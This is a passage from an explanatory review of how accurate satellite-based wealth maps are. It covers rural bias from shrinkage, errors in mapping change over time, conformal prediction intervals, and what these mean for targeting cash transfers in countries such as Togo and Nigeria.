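Shrinkage, the pulling of predictions towards the national mean, explains the pattern in the eight countries. Rural places are poorer on average, so shrinkage makes them look richer than they are. Aiken and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the measured wealth until its squared error matched the map's. Rural places also ranked too rich on the noisy measurements in most countries, usually by more than they did on the maps.

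The maps avoided some of this bias because they relied heavily on signs of urban development. Aiken and colleagues trained a second model only to distinguish urban places from rural ones, then used its output to rank places by wealth. Its rank correlation with measured wealth was 0.75 in Honduras and 0.74 in Peru, compared with 0.82 and 0.83 for the model trained on wealth itself. Relying on these signs keeps rural places low in the ranking, but it also makes poor urban neighbourhoods look well off. The second effect seems to be stronger in the Philippines, where wealth and urbanisation are less closely related than in most of the other countries. The relationship is weakest in the United States, where the urban model's rank correlation with wealth was only 0.24.

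There is little direct evidence for these causes. Aiken and colleagues compared the 100 random splits within each country. Splits with more shrinkage gave rural places less aid in all ten countries, but the correlation was clearly different from zero only in Kenya, at −0.31. Reliance on urban development was clearly correlated with extra rural aid only in the United States, at 0.47. The explanation fits differences between countries better than differences between splits.

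### How far recalibration helps

Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. Mean calibration adds one constant to all rural predictions and another to all urban ones, so that each group's average prediction in the training data matches its average measured wealth. If rural training places have an average measured wealth of −0.5 and an average prediction of −0.4, every rural prediction falls by 0.1. Threshold calibration keeps the predictions unchanged but sets separate cut-offs for urban and rural places, so that each group receives the share of aid implied by the training survey.

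Mean calibration often brought the rural share of aid closer to the survey's and raised R² by up to 0.02. But it increased the rural share everywhere, which can make the error worse in the Philippines and the United States. In Mexico it gave rural places too much. Threshold calibration matched the survey's rural share in all ten countries, within statistical uncertainty. This was expected because the training and test places came from the same random split, and the match may not hold in an unsurveyed region.

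Both corrections need an urban or rural label for every place on the map. When Aiken and colleagues used labels predicted from satellite images instead of official ones, threshold calibration did not help and mean calibration made no significant difference in most countries. The predicted labels came from the same images as the wealth estimates, so they probably added little information.

Even with perfect labels, neither correction changes how rural places rank against each other. If the R² among rural places is 0.4, a village one standard deviation below the rural average still appears only 0.4 standard deviations below it after a correction shifts the whole group.

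### Unsurveyed areas in East Africa

Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, found that a model extended into unsurveyed areas of East Africa overestimates welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places whose economies depend on a single sector. It tends to underestimate welfare in richer, more urban places with more varied economies. The Asian Development Bank published an earlier version as a working paper in September 2025 (Ru, Tennant and colleagues, 2025), so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

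Shrinkage would produce this pattern when the features only partly identify a group. A district where everyone depends on one crop may look much the same from above as one where farmers also trade and work for wages. The model then gives both the same middling value, which is too high for the poorer district.

Ru and colleagues also tested whether spatial methods would give less biased predictions. The methods improved overall accuracy but helped only marginally in the places where models usually do worst. This may be because such methods often learn from nearby survey data, which unsurveyed areas lack.

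A new model can have a better average score without predicting any better in the places that are hardest to predict. Suppose wealth has a variance of 1 across a country, and the old model's mean squared error is 0.8 in the poorest and most remote fifth of places and 0.3 in the rest. The overall error is 0.4, so R² is 0.6. If the new model cuts the error to 0.2 in the easier places but leaves it at 0.8 in the hardest fifth, R² rises to 0.68.

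### The RWI's record in poorer regions

Chi and colleagues report no evidence that their model performed worse in poorer regions, a known weakness of maps based on night-time lights. They used a different comparison from the one behind the East African findings, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They plotted each country's R² from random cross-validation against its GDP per person, and also related R² to countries' characteristics in a regression. The model did slightly worse in upper-middle-income countries than in lower-middle-income ones, and low-income countries did not differ significantly.

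Similar R² values in poorer and less poor countries are good evidence that the model separates richer from poorer villages about as well in both. They do not show how accurate the model is for the poorest villages within each country. If R² were 0.6 in both Malawi and Peru, the map could overestimate the wealth of the poorest fifth of villages by 0.56 standard deviations in both countries, and comparing the R² values would not reveal the error.

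Chi and colleagues regressed error size on the characteristics of surveyed villages, and their result is closer to the findings on rural places. With the other characteristics held constant, the error was 0.075 lower in built-up areas, about a fifth of the average error they estimate for Angola. They used absolute errors, so the result shows that predictions for the countryside are less accurate, but not whether they are too high or too low. The expected errors they publish for each cell have the same limitation.

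### Distance from the training data

The same regression shows larger errors in villages far from survey clusters. Each doubling of the distance to the nearest cluster adds about 0.015 to the error, so a village 80 km away would have an error about 0.06 larger than one 5 km away. This effect is modest, about a quarter as large per doubling as that of distance to the nearest other surveyed country. Having more clusters within 50 or 250 km lowers the error a little, but having more within 1,000 km raises it, which suggests that the regression partly reflects something other than distance.

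The villages in this analysis all had survey data, so it may understate the errors in areas that surveyors never reach. Chi and colleagues estimate a lower average error for Afghanistan (0.22), which supplied no training data, than for Benin (0.32) and Angola (0.37), which supplied 540 and 625 clusters respectively. The Afghan figure is itself a prediction from this weak regression, so it does not show that the map is more accurate in Afghanistan than in Angola.

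Physical distance is also an incomplete measure, because a mountain village can be near a surveyed town and have little in common with it. Similarity matters between countries too, since the models that Chi and colleagues trained on one country generally did best in nearby and similar countries. A tester should therefore group places by how much their features differ from the training data as well as by distance.

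### Breakdowns that reveal these errors

| Group the test places by | Report for each group | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Measured wealth, in fifths | Average signed error and RMSE | Poor places that look too rich |
| Predicted wealth, in fifths | Average prediction and average measurement | Predictions that are wrong at face value |
| Urban and rural | Average signed error, RMSE and rank correlation | Bias between town and country, and poor ranking within either |
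| Distance from training data, in kilometres and in features | RMSE, average signed error and the share of map cells in the group | Accuracy that holds only near surveyed places |

The signed error is the prediction minus the measurement. Positive and negative errors can cancel when averaged, so a tester also needs the RMSE. R² is a poor choice for groups based on wealth. In the example with a national R² of 0.6, R² within the poorest fifth is −1.7, partly because of the bias and partly because wealth varies little within that group.

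Survey noise distorts the breakdown by measured wealth, since some villages appear poorest partly because the survey happened to sample their poorer households. A tester can avoid this by randomly splitting each village's households into two halves, then using one half to assign the village to a wealth fifth and the other to calculate the error, so that an unlucky draw in the first half doesn't affect the second. The groups will be slightly less extreme than the true fifths, because noise still puts some villages in the wrong group.

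The groups also overlap. Remote places are often both rural and poor, so a larger error in rural places may come from their distance to the nearest survey cluster. Comparing rural and urban places at similar distances would help separate the two effects, but small surveys can't be divided very finely. Splitting Senegal's 214 clusters into fifths by wealth leaves about 43 in each. With errors like those in the example, the average error for the poorest fifth would have a standard error of about 0.08, small enough to detect a bias of 0.56. Dividing that fifth into urban and rural places, and then into near and far ones, would leave about eleven clusters in each group and double the standard error to 0.16.

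## Does accuracy across places mean accuracy over time?

A wealth map can be accurate in rich and poor places, both near surveyed villages and far from them, and still fail to show which places have become richer since the last survey. Most differences in wealth between places last for years, so a model can learn to predict them without learning to detect change.

In *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sarmadi, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to turn satellite images of Tanzania into features, then fitted a model to predict village wealth in DHS surveys from those features. They fitted the model separately to surveys from three periods and tested each version on all three.

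| Surveys used for training | R² on surveys from 2003–08 | R² on surveys from 2009–12 | R² on surveys from 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–08 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2009–12 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2015–17 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

All the images came from 2016, so each version of the model predicts the same wealth for a village in 2003 as in 2017, and a map of change would show zero everywhere. Yet the version trained on the oldest surveys was as accurate on the newest surveys as on those from its own period. Rescaling the DHS wealth index makes this consistency easier to achieve because it removes growth shared by the whole country.

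Training on one year and testing on another is still a useful check. A good score shows that the link between features and wealth holds beyond one round of interviews. But when the ranking of places hardly moves, a model that predicts no change will also score well. To find out whether a model detects change, a tester has to compare predicted changes with measured ones. It also helps to know how well the old survey alone would have predicted the new one.

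### How long differences in wealth last

Chi and colleagues made that second comparison for the 33 countries with at least two DHS surveys since 2000. They averaged wealth within second-level administrative units, roughly districts, and compared the latest survey with the one before it. In the median country, the earlier survey alone explained 81% of the variation in district wealth in the later one (R² = 0.81). A map with a similar R² across districts may therefore add little to an old survey in the districts that the survey covered.

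Persistence also helps to explain why old training data reduced the RWI's accuracy so little. When Chi and colleagues trained a model only on the 24 countries with a DHS since 2015, it was about as accurate as the model trained on all 56.

Zheng and colleagues found much less persistence between censuses ten years apart. The R² between the earlier and later census was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. These figures are not comparable with 0.81.

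The most important difference is probably the metric. Chi and colleagues' comparison of rescaled DHS scores leaves out national growth, while Zheng and colleagues' R² counts a rise in the average as error. If the correlation between the two censuses were 0.9 (an r² of 0.81) and wealth were equally spread in both years, the formula linking r² and R² would give an R² of 0.42 for a rise in average wealth of 0.62 standard deviations, and −0.71 for a rise of 1.23. Changes in places' relative wealth alone are unlikely to explain Mozambique's R² of −0.71. If the average and the spread had stayed the same, the correlation would have to be only 0.15, which would make a place's wealth in 2007 almost useless for predicting its wealth in 2017.

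The censuses are also further apart than DHS rounds, which usually come every three to five years. If the correlation is 0.9 over each of two consecutive intervals of that length, it falls to 0.81 over both, and r² falls to 0.66.

The units also differ, and two countries can't represent 33. Zheng and colleagues compared census enumeration areas, the small areas into which census organisers divide a country. A new road or market can transform one of these areas while barely changing its district's average. Sampling noise has the opposite effect, since a district's DHS average may come from a few dozen households, while a census average comes from all of them. Without that noise, the 0.81 would be higher.

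### How two good maps make a bad map of change

The obvious way to map change is to make a map for each of two years and subtract one from the other. Here are four villages whose wealth rose by either 1 or 3 points in ten years:

| Village | Wealth in 2010 | Map for 2010 | Wealth in 2020 | Map for 2020 | True change | Mapped change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | +1 | +1 |
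| B | 20 | 18 | 23 | 25 | +3 | +7 |
| C | 30 | 28 | 31 | 29 | +1 | +1 |
| D | 40 | 42 | 43 | 41 | +3 | −1 |

Every value on both maps is within 2 points of the truth, and each map has an R² of 0.97. But the map of change, made by subtracting one from the other, has an R² of −7. It shows Village D becoming poorer, although Village D gained as much as any other. An error of 2 points matters little when comparing villages on one map, because the richest and poorest are at least 30 points apart. Subtraction can double that error to 4 points, while the villages' true changes differ by only 2 points.

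The general rule needs two correlations. Let c be the correlation between places' true wealth in the two years, and g the correlation between the map's errors in the two years. If the variance of wealth and the variance of the errors are the same in both years, and the average error is too, then

R² (change) = 1 − [1 − R² (levels)] × (1 − g) / (1 − c)

The next table applies this to a pair of maps that each have an R² of 0.85.

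| Correlation of the map's errors (g) | Wealth correlation (c) of 0.5 | Wealth correlation of 0.7 | Wealth correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

When wealth persists over time, it is easy to predict, but changes in it are hard to predict. As persistence (c) rises towards 1, the true changes get smaller while the prediction errors stay as large as before.

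Subtracting one year's map from another's removes errors that are the same in both, such as rating a mining town too low because miners' wages don't show in images. Errors from clouds, a different season or a new satellite sensor differ between the years, so they remain in the estimated change. A modeller can also train a model directly on measured changes. This avoids very negative scores, because a model that finds no useful signal will predict about the same change everywhere. However, a map from such a model can't show which places gained most.

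Survey noise is also a bigger problem when measuring change. In the earlier example with seven households per cell, a noise variance of 0.2 limited a perfect map to an R² of 0.83. If true wealth in those cells had a correlation of 0.9 between two years, true changes would have a variance of 0.2. The noise from the two surveys would add up to 0.4, so a perfect map of change would reach an R² of only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33.

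### What the earlier tests of change found

Yeh and colleagues, whose score rose from 70% for African villages to 83% for districts, also tested predictions of change. The DHS draws new clusters in every round, so they matched each cluster to the nearest one in an earlier survey and treated the difference as change. They also used a smaller World Bank survey, the Living Standards Measurement Study (LSMS), whose interviewers return to the same households.

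The models explained 15–17% of the variation in measured changes in held-out villages, whichever of the two surveys the changes came from. Wealth had risen by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations, much less than the typical error of 0.55 standard deviations in a map with an R² of 0.7. A simulation by Yeh and colleagues suggested that no model could do much better against such noisy measurements.

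They then had the model predict an index built from the assets each household had gained or lost, instead of the difference between two wealth scores. This index varies more over time than that difference, and the model explained 35% of its variation among villages and about 50% among districts. These figures are higher, but they don't measure how well the model predicts changes in the usual wealth index.

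Yeh and colleagues also found that night-time lights predicted differences in wealth between villages about as well as daytime images did, but were much worse at predicting changes in wealth over time. Daytime images explained 15% of the variation in those changes and night-time lights explained less than 1%, probably because the lights had hardly changed in the places studied.

Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos (2024), in *Limitations of Non-Traditional Data*, ran a larger test with LSMS data from Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. The data covered 17,445 households in 2,128 clusters, each visited at least twice between 2007 and 2021. One model predicted a cluster's average wealth across its visits, and another predicted how far each visit departed from that average. The best models explained 52% of the differences between clusters but less than 4% of the differences over time.

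The two predictions combined had an R² of 0.49 when scored on all the visits at once. A reader who saw only that figure could easily take it for the accuracy of yearly estimates. Asset wealth had a standard deviation of 1.00 across all clusters and years but only 0.22 within a cluster over time, so changes over time made up at most 5% of the total variance. A model that predicted every cluster's average correctly but missed every change would still have an R² of at least 0.95.

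Low variation can't be the only reason the models failed, because household consumption varied far more over time and they explained less than 1% of that variation. For asset wealth, limiting the test to visits at least three years apart raised the share explained only to 7%. Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos also found that whenever a model of change fitted its training data better, it did worse on validation data, a sign that it was fitting noise.

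### What Tempov achieved with censuses

Full censuses have little sampling noise, so the pairs of censuses from Malawi and Mozambique allow a much cleaner test of change. Zheng and colleagues used them to compare Tempov with several older models and other foundation models. They divided each country's data into five parts and tested the models on each part in turn.

| R² on held-out places | Malawi | Mozambique |
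|---|---|---|
| Wealth in the earlier census | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Wealth in the later census | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Change between the censuses | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Many of the other models scored close to zero on change. They were trained on the same census data, so noisy labels can't explain their failure, and the choice of model evidently matters. Zheng and colleagues credit Tempov's pretraining on pairs of images from different seasons, which taught the network to give both images similar features. Without this training, a model may mistake a field's change from green one year to brown another for a change in wealth. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic, High-Resolution Wealth Measurement in Data-Scarce Environments*, had already found that transformers, the type of network behind Tempov, measured change most accurately in tests on census extracts from four African countries.

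Tempov's results show that public satellite images can reveal local changes in wealth. They don't imply an R² of 0.69 elsewhere, because a decade of large changes is the easiest case. If the predicted changes are differences between two maps of levels, the formula above gives a rough idea of how much the period matters. Malawi's figures are consistent with a correlation of 0.5 between the two maps' errors and 0.77 between true wealth in the two years. Over a shorter period, with a correlation of 0.9 between true wealth at the start and end, maps of the same quality would have an R² of only about 0.3 for change.

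The training data were also unusually rich. A country with two full censuses doesn't need a satellite map of the change between them, so Zheng and colleagues ran a more realistic test, training Tempov on all of the later census and only 5% of the earlier one. R² for the earlier year's wealth was 0.62 in Malawi and 0.51 in Mozambique. Tempov still beat its competitors, but R² for the change in wealth was 0.31 and 0.29, which means its typical error was about 84% as large as the error from assuming that every place changed by the average amount.

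These level scores are much higher than the agreement between the two censuses, 0.42 and −0.71. A stronger baseline would be the full census with its average corrected using the same 5% of places. That correction is easy to make and would remove the shift in average wealth that probably accounts for much of the low agreement.

Zheng and colleagues ran Tempov on images from up to a decade after its training census, with no labels from the later year. It kept much of its accuracy on levels, and adding 5% of the later census restored most of the accuracy it had lost. This is stronger evidence than the Tanzanian test because both the images and the labels came from different years, but it still tests levels rather than changes over time.

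Zheng and colleagues have also published a map of how wealth changed across Africa between 2015 and 2025, in squares 6 km wide. To make it, they trained Tempov on DHS clusters from 34 countries. Seven of the countries had surveys from only one year, and only six had any from 2023 or later. They compared the mapped changes with national trends in GDP per person in eight countries and found them generally consistent. But they estimate that country-level factors account for only about a third of the variation in the mapped changes. The national comparison can't test the rest, which is the local detail a 6 km map is meant to provide.

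### Fewer surveys to learn from and to test against

Testing predicted change directly requires measurements from two dates, and US funding cuts have made the next round of surveys less certain. The US government cancelled a 2024–2029 contract, worth about $237 million, for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). Abdel Ghany estimates that this affected about 60 planned surveys. The research organisation PRB, in *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys*, dates the termination to 24 February 2025, while Abdel Ghany gives a slightly earlier date.

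The programme has survived in a smaller form. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that 15 surveys were in progress in May 2026 and that six new datasets had come out in the previous six months. The emergency grants from the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies total $43 million, and the DHS Program says that several donors and host countries are paying to complete particular surveys. Research on survey methods and technical support for national statistical offices have stopped, according to Abdel Ghany. Nobody has secured money for the years after the Gates grant ends. A United Nations task force plans to propose long-term solutions in March 2027.

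After the cuts, new researchers could not register for DHS data, and registered users could not add countries. King, in *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users*, reports that registration has reopened. Outside researchers can therefore use the existing data to train and check wealth maps again.

A smaller DHS may harm maps of levels less than one might expect. Zheng and colleagues trained Tempov on Malawi's 2008 census, then added places from a 2016 household survey. With only 144 places, a tenth of the survey, Tempov was about as accurate as other foundation models were with the whole survey. Old labels also help because they still describe most of the differences between places.

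Funding cuts will harm maps of change more, because these maps need recent labels to be accurate and are tested against censuses or surveys that return to the same places. Abdel Ghany notes that the US cuts affected censuses too. In *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems*, the UN's Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys (2025) asked the statistical offices of 130 low- and middle-income countries about their budgets. Of the 68 that replied, 45 had lost funding since January 2025. Offices that had lost funding may have been more or less likely to reply than others, so the share among all 130 is uncertain.

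In July 2026 the DHS Program listed new surveys of Kenya (2025), Nigeria (2025) and Togo (2026) among the datasets it expected to release soon. They are at least seven years newer than the surveys used to train the RWI in these countries, so they could show how accurate the map still is. They could also show how district averages have changed, but not how individual villages have, because the DHS will have sampled new clusters.

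Mapmakers will want to train on these surveys as soon as they appear. If they do so before anyone has compared the surveys with existing maps, they will lose one of the few chances to test a prediction on a later year. Publishing the predictions for 2025 and 2026 before the survey data come out would avoid this with almost no extra work.

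## Is a map with a high R² accurate enough to act on?

Governments use wealth maps to help decide who receives money. Togo used the RWI to direct mobile-money payments during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Meta (2022) reports that the programme paid more than $23 million to over 800,000 people. Nigeria also based cash transfers on the RWI. Such programmes have to decide whether each place qualifies, whereas R² summarises the errors across all places.

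### What an R² of 0.75 means for a single place

Pettersson and colleagues worked out how uncertain each prediction was. They trained a neural network on survey clusters, which they call neighbourhoods, from 38 African countries, using a series of daytime and night-time satellite images of a 6.72 km-wide square for each one. They kept neighbourhoods in different test groups more than 9.5 km apart so that their squares would not overlap, which left 67,829 neighbourhoods. R² was 0.75 on held-out neighbourhoods, compared with 0.56 to 0.76 in eight recent papers they reviewed.

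They also calculated a 90% prediction interval for every neighbourhood. The median interval was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point International Wealth Index. An interval of that width centred on the average neighbourhood runs from 18.1 to 46.8. Households near the bottom of that range have basic floors and few durable goods, while those near the top have televisions and refrigerators. The range contains 39.7% of all the values interviewers measured across Africa, and the model can't rule out any of them for an average neighbourhood.

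Wide intervals follow from the definition of R², although Pettersson and colleagues describe the intervals as wider than one might expect from such a high R². The typical error is √(1 − R²) standard deviations of wealth, and a 90% interval is 3.29 times as wide as that if the errors are normally distributed. At an R² of 0.75, the typical error is 0.5 standard deviations, so the interval is about 1.6 standard deviations wide.

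Under the same assumption, the share of places that a map puts on the correct side of the median is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between predictions and measurements. The table assumes that both are normally distributed and that R² equals r².

| R² | Width of a 90% interval, in standard deviations of wealth | Share of all places inside it, if centred on the mean | Places on the correct side of the median |
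|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 76% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 59% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 13% | 97% |

The African model's median interval contains fewer places than the 59% in the table, probably because wealth there is not normally distributed and the intervals vary in width. They are wide in most of North Africa but not in Egypt. The last column is more worrying for a programme that wants to help the poorer half of a country. Even with an R² of 0.9, the map puts one place in ten in the wrong half.

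### How conformal calibration works

The intervals are built from predicted percentiles. To predict the 95th percentile, the researchers train the network with a penalty of 0.95 for every point by which a prediction is too low and 0.05 for every point by which it is too high. If 10% of the measurements are above the predictions, raising every prediction by one point lowers the average penalty by about 0.95 × 0.1 and raises it by about 0.05 × 0.9, a net reduction. The reduction disappears when only 5% of the measurements are above the predictions. Reversing the penalties gives the 5th percentile, and the two predictions together form a 90% interval.

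A network trained this way is not guaranteed to get the percentiles right in new places. On held-out neighbourhoods, the uncalibrated 90% intervals contained the measured value only 79.5% of the time, missing about one neighbourhood in five instead of one in ten.

Conformal calibration corrects this with measurements that the model has not trained on. Pettersson and colleagues trained on three of their five groups of neighbourhoods, used the fourth for calibration and kept the fifth for testing. Here is the procedure with 19 calibration villages:

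1. For each village, calculate how far the measured value lies outside the predicted interval. If the interval is 20 to 40 and the measurement is 45, the score is 5. If the measurement is 30, the score is −10, because it lies 10 points inside the nearer end.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Suppose that 15 villages are inside their intervals and the other four miss by 1, 2, 4 and 9 points.
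3. For 90% coverage, take the score at position 0.9 × (19 + 1), which is the 18th. Here it is 4.
4. Extend every interval by 4 points at both ends, so that 20 to 40 becomes 16 to 44.

This gives 90% because a new village of the same kind as the 19 is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the villages are ranked by score. The extended interval contains the new village's measured value if its score is among the 18 lowest, and the chance of that is 18/20. This reasoning doesn't depend on the model's structure, so it also holds for a bad model, though a bad model gets wider intervals. After calibration, the African intervals contained 90.0% of the held-out measurements.

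This argument relies on a condition statisticians call exchangeability, which holds if the calibration villages and the new ones are like random draws from the same population. The African test nearly met this condition because both sets of villages came from the same surveys. But a calibration set from 2015 may not represent errors in 2026, and one from Ghana may not represent errors in Chad. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent calibration survey in each region where a programme will use the predictions.

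Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all places. If four-fifths of the places are rural, and the intervals contain the measured value for 95% of rural villages and 70% of urban neighbourhoods, overall coverage is exactly 90%. But an urban programme would find 30% of measured values outside the intervals, three times the expected 10%. Calibrating the intervals separately for each group solves this if the group has enough surveyed places.

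The measured value is what the DHS recorded, so the interval allows for chance differences in which households the interviewers visited. It is probably a little too wide for the village's actual average. The interval doesn't cover errors that the survey repeats everywhere, such as leaving out livestock, because they affect the calibration data too.

The confidence intervals that Chi and colleagues describe for the RWI are estimates of each cell's expected error, from a regression on local characteristics that explained 9% of the variation in error size. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% range extends about 2.06 times the average error in each direction, so the 0.37 they estimate for Angola would mean a range of about 0.76 either way. Because the regression explains so little, these estimates are more useful for judging the rough size of a country's errors than for deciding which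 cells to trust.

### Which neighbourhoods fall below a poverty line?

Many programmes need to know only whether a place is above or below a threshold. Pettersson and colleagues set the threshold at 20 points on the wealth index. Judging from the error rates they report, about 35% of their neighbourhoods fell below it. They compared four ways of classifying held-out neighbourhoods.

| Rule | Poor neighbourhoods wrongly placed above the line | Other neighbourhoods wrongly placed below it | Neighbourhoods classified |
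|---|---|---|---|
| Use the single best prediction | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Classify only if the uncalibrated interval is all on one side | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| The same, with ordinary calibrated 95% intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| The same, with intervals calibrated for this line | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

The single best prediction was right for 84.3% of neighbourhoods, close to the 83% that the normal calculation gives for an R² of 0.75. Out of 1,000 neighbourhoods, about 353 would be poor. Aid based on the predictions would reach 282 of these, miss 71, and also go to 86 that are not poor, so nearly a quarter of the neighbourhoods receiving aid would be ineligible. The error rate was higher for poor neighbourhoods (20%) than for the others (13%), as one would expect from predictions that shrink towards the mean.

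Ordinary calibrated intervals lead to very few mistakes but leave two-thirds of the neighbourhoods undecided. They are stricter than the task requires because they guard against predictions that are too high or too low, at every level of wealth. A poor neighbourhood is misplaced only if the lower end of its interval is above 20, so the upper end doesn't matter, and neither do errors in neighbourhoods that aren't poor.

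Pettersson and colleagues' rule, conformalized thresholding, therefore calibrates the two ends of the interval separately. For the lower end, it uses only calibration neighbourhoods measured at 20 or below, and scores each by how far its lower end lies above 20. With 199 such neighbourhoods and a 5% limit, it takes the 190th smallest score and shifts every lower end down by that amount. If that score is negative, the lower ends move up, and the rule can classify more places. It adjusts the upper ends in the same way, using neighbourhoods measured above 20 that it has not already classified as above 20.

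This rule decided twice as many cases as the ordinary calibrated intervals while keeping both error rates at 5%. It classified 69.3% of the neighbourhoods, 93% of them correctly. It returned "indeterminate" for the other 30.7%, and a programme still has to decide how to handle those.

The 5% limits apply separately to neighbourhoods that are truly poor and those that are not, so they don't directly determine what share of the selected neighbourhoods are poor. If only 50 of a region's 1,000 neighbourhoods are poor, wrongly selecting 5% of the other 950 adds about 48 ineligible neighbourhoods, nearly as many as the 50 poor ones.

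### Surveying only the doubtful places

Indeterminate neighbourhoods are the obvious places to send interviewers. Pettersson and colleagues tested this in a simulated aid programme for 17 African countries with DHS surveys completed after 2020. For each country, they used a model trained only on other countries and counted a neighbourhood as eligible if it was in the poorest quarter of that country's own survey.

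The SAFE procedure requires the programme to set the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to miss. SAFE uses this limit to screen out neighbourhoods confidently predicted to be above the eligibility line. It pays those confidently predicted to be below the line without a visit, and surveys the rest to find out which are eligible. Paying more neighbourhoods without a visit saves on interviews but sends more money to ineligible places. SAFE tries 101 settings for this trade-off and keeps the one estimated to deliver the most money per recipient, based on the calibration data.

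At every permitted exclusion rate from 0 to 30%, SAFE delivered more per eligible recipient on average than paying everyone equally, surveying everyone first or using ordinary calibrated intervals. As the permitted rate rose, its results came closer to those of a programme designed with each neighbourhood's wealth known in advance. SAFE mostly paid poor rural areas directly, withheld money from dense cities and sent interviewers to many smaller cities.

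The size of SAFE's advantage depends heavily on the assumed budget. A survey costs 100 per neighbourhood and the total budget is the same, so surveying everyone would use up all the money. The table shows what each eligible neighbourhood would receive if the programme must not miss any, first with the simulated budget and then with one ten times as large.

| Budget per neighbourhood | Pay everyone equally | Survey everyone, then pay the poorest quarter | Know everyone's wealth in advance |
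|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,600 | 4,000 |

With the larger budget, a full survey already achieves 90% of what is possible, so no map could improve on it by more than about 11%. Pettersson and colleagues cite research suggesting that finding eligible people can cost about as much as the payments needed to lift everyone out of poverty, which makes their low budget more realistic. Still, the case for satellite predictions is strongest where payments are small relative to the cost of an interview.

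The simulation also assumes that a visit always reveals a neighbourhood's true status and that every country has a survey to calibrate with. A ten-year-old survey doesn't fully meet the second assumption, because the model's errors may have changed since then. Eligibility in the simulation is all or nothing, so missing a neighbourhood just below the line counts as much as missing the poorest one.

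### Would the RWI have reached the poorest households?

Chi and colleagues used the government surveys of Togo and Nigeria to simulate a different kind of programme, with enough money for a quarter of the population. It starts with the poorest places on the map and pays every household there, then moves to the next poorest until the money runs out. The households it should reach are the poorest quarter in the government survey. They also simulated programmes that chose places by average wealth in the latest DHS.

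They report accuracy, the share of households that the programme treats correctly by paying the poorest quarter and not paying the rest. In Togo it was 73%. Choosing a quarter of households at random would give 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 62.5%, and paying nobody would give 75%. Accuracy is a poor yardstick here because three-quarters of the households should get nothing. The share of the poorest quarter who receive money is easier to interpret. Chi and colleagues list it in the 2021 version of their article:

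| How the programme chooses places | Togo: accuracy | Togo: poorest quarter reached | Nigeria: accuracy | Nigeria: poorest quarter reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 25% |
| DHS average of the prefecture or state | 70% | 39% | 75% | 49% |
| Nearest DHS cluster | 73% | 45% | 76% | 53% |
| DHS average of the canton or ward, gaps filled from the nearest surveyed one | 72% | 44% | 77% | 54% |
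| RWI average of the canton or ward | 73% | 47% | 78% | 56% |
| RWI of the 2.4 km cell | 73% | 47% | 79% | 57% |
| DHS average of the canton or ward, surveyed ones only | 76% | 53% | 83% | 66% |

Targeting by the RWI reached nearly twice as many of the poorest households as random selection would in Togo, and more than twice as many in Nigeria, but it still missed about half of them in each country. Targeting by place could not reach them all, because poor households often live near better-off ones.

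For the smallest units, plain survey averages are slightly less accurate than the RWI once the units without surveyed households are filled in, at 72% against 73% in Togo and 77% against 78% in Nigeria. The last row seems to show the opposite because it gives the survey averages 76% and 83%, the figures printed in the main table of both versions of the article. A note in the published version says that the researchers filled in the units without surveyed households, but these figures match the calculation in the 2021 supplement that leaves those units out. That calculation counts only 4,509 of the 6,149 households in Togo and 5,968 of the 22,060 in Nigeria. The supplement labels it impossible to implement, since a real programme can't ignore 86% of Nigeria's wards.

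The map seems a little better than a recent DHS used on its own. At the level of cantons and wards, it reached 47% of the poorest quarter in Togo, compared with 44% for the DHS, and 56% compared with 54% in Nigeria. The difference in Togo is about 46 of the roughly 1,540 poorest households in the sample, ignoring survey weights. The DHS averages worked well where the survey had interviewed people, but the tables don't show how the RWI did for those same households.

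The published table also has an R² column, which gives squared correlations, as do the article's other comparisons with household surveys. The notes to the 2021 version call the column a correlation, so a reader could mistake Togo's 0.60 for r, which is 0.77.

Chi and colleagues argue that the gains should be larger in countries without a recent survey, where the alternative is much worse. That is plausible, but the map was trained without data from some of these countries and may be less accurate there. Real programmes add criteria such as a household's answers to a short questionnaire, so the payments in Togo and Nigeria may have been better targeted than the simulations suggest.

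The advantage disappears when the comparison is with a stronger method. In the Mexican simulation, Corral and colleagues found that machine learning with public geographic data was no better at targeting than traditional poverty maps, which also use a census.

### Using predicted wealth as research data

Researchers also use wealth maps as though they were measurements. *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* (Antar, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compares the same places before and after World Bank and Chinese aid projects started. The DHS can't support this comparison because it visits new clusters each time, so the paper uses satellite estimates of the International Wealth Index as the outcome in its regressions. The estimates cover 2,166 DHS clusters in 35 countries over four three-year periods from 2002 to 2013.

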